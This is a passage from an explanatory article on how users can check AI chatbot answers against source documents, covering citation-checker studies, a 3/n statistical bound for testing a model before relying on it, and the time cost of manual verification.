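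Summaries of long news articles were harder to check. The checker caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, and the better of the two fast models caught 21. That model often missed a single wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary, such as a wrong quantity or two sides swapped. Checking one sentence at a time exposed several of these errors, and a user who pastes an answer into a second chatbot can also have it checked sentence by sentence.

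Checkers often have trouble with claims that a source only partly supports. *AtomCite* (2026) describes a checker for page citations in long documents. It caught 97–99% of the errors that two people had confirmed, and every error it missed was a claim that the page partly supported.

Checkers can also accept a source that shares a claim's topic but doesn't support it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models a legal passage, a citation and the text it pointed to. The models detected 93–100% of citations to the wrong case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they detected only 37–61% of the errors in court opinions and 52–83% in legal briefs.

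About two-thirds of GPT-5's misses involved a claim that the page expressly stated something that wasn't there. Many of the passages quoted the cited case. In 92% of GPT-5's misses among these, the quoted words weren't on the page, so an ordinary text search would have caught the error.

Verma then told the models to check for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the same topic. They caught more wrong pages but also rejected more good citations. Verma concludes that the instructions made the models more sceptical but no better at telling wrong pages from good ones. That seems too pessimistic, because in court opinions the detection rate rose by more than the false alarm rate for 13 of the 14 model configurations. Claude Opus 4.6 went from catching 36.5% of wrong pages to 51.5%, while its false alarm rate rose from 4.1% to 5.1%.

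Omissions are still the hardest errors for a checker to find. A three-stage checker that Fox and colleagues built for clinical notes found the missing fact in only about 18% of 131 pairs of notes.

### Testing before trusting

The tenant can test the model before relying on it, instead of checking every answer. She should include questions that her lease answers, plausible questions that it doesn't, and some that it answers in an unexpected way, such as the one about the notice period. She should write down the right answers before she starts.

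If a document has no unusual terms, she can add one to a copy, for instance by changing the notice period to 37 days wherever it appears. She should test with the model, settings and instruction she will use later. If she plans to ask many questions in one chat, she should test the model that way too.

Suppose the model passes every question. If it fails each question with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n questions is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

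(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So np is about 3, and the bound is about 3/n.

| Questions without a failure | Approximate bound (3/n) | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

After ten clean answers, the model could still be failing on a quarter of such questions. The bound applies only to the mix of questions in the test. If 30 clean answers include ten for each kind of question, the overall bound is 9.5%, but the bound for questions about missing information alone is still 25.9%. A single failure in 30 raises the overall bound to about 15%.

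Even a small test can expose a bad set-up. A model that fails on 30% of questions has a 97% chance of failing at least once in ten questions, but one that fails on 5% has only a 40% chance.

As with a confidence threshold, the bound holds only if the test questions resemble the ones she will ask. She would learn little more from ten rewordings of the deposit question than from one.

### Checks that cost as much as reading

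At two minutes a question, ten questions take 20 minutes and 300 take ten hours. The tenant could read her lease several times in ten hours.

Users can find a quotation and read the clause around it in a minute or two without training, but they may need expertise to decide what the clause means. In Verma's study, three legal analysts judged ten citations from each of two collections, and all agreed on nine from one and eight from the other. Someone reading a hospital letter may easily find the quoted sentence and still not know whether it supports the model's claim about a treatment.

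Answers that something is missing from a document take the most work to check, because the model has no passage to quote. If the answer is that a lease doesn't mention pets, the tenant can search for "pet", "cat" and "animal", but she would miss a ban on "livestock". To be sure, she has to read the whole lease, as she would to check whether a summary left something out. That might take half an hour for a ten-page lease, but few people would do it for forty files.
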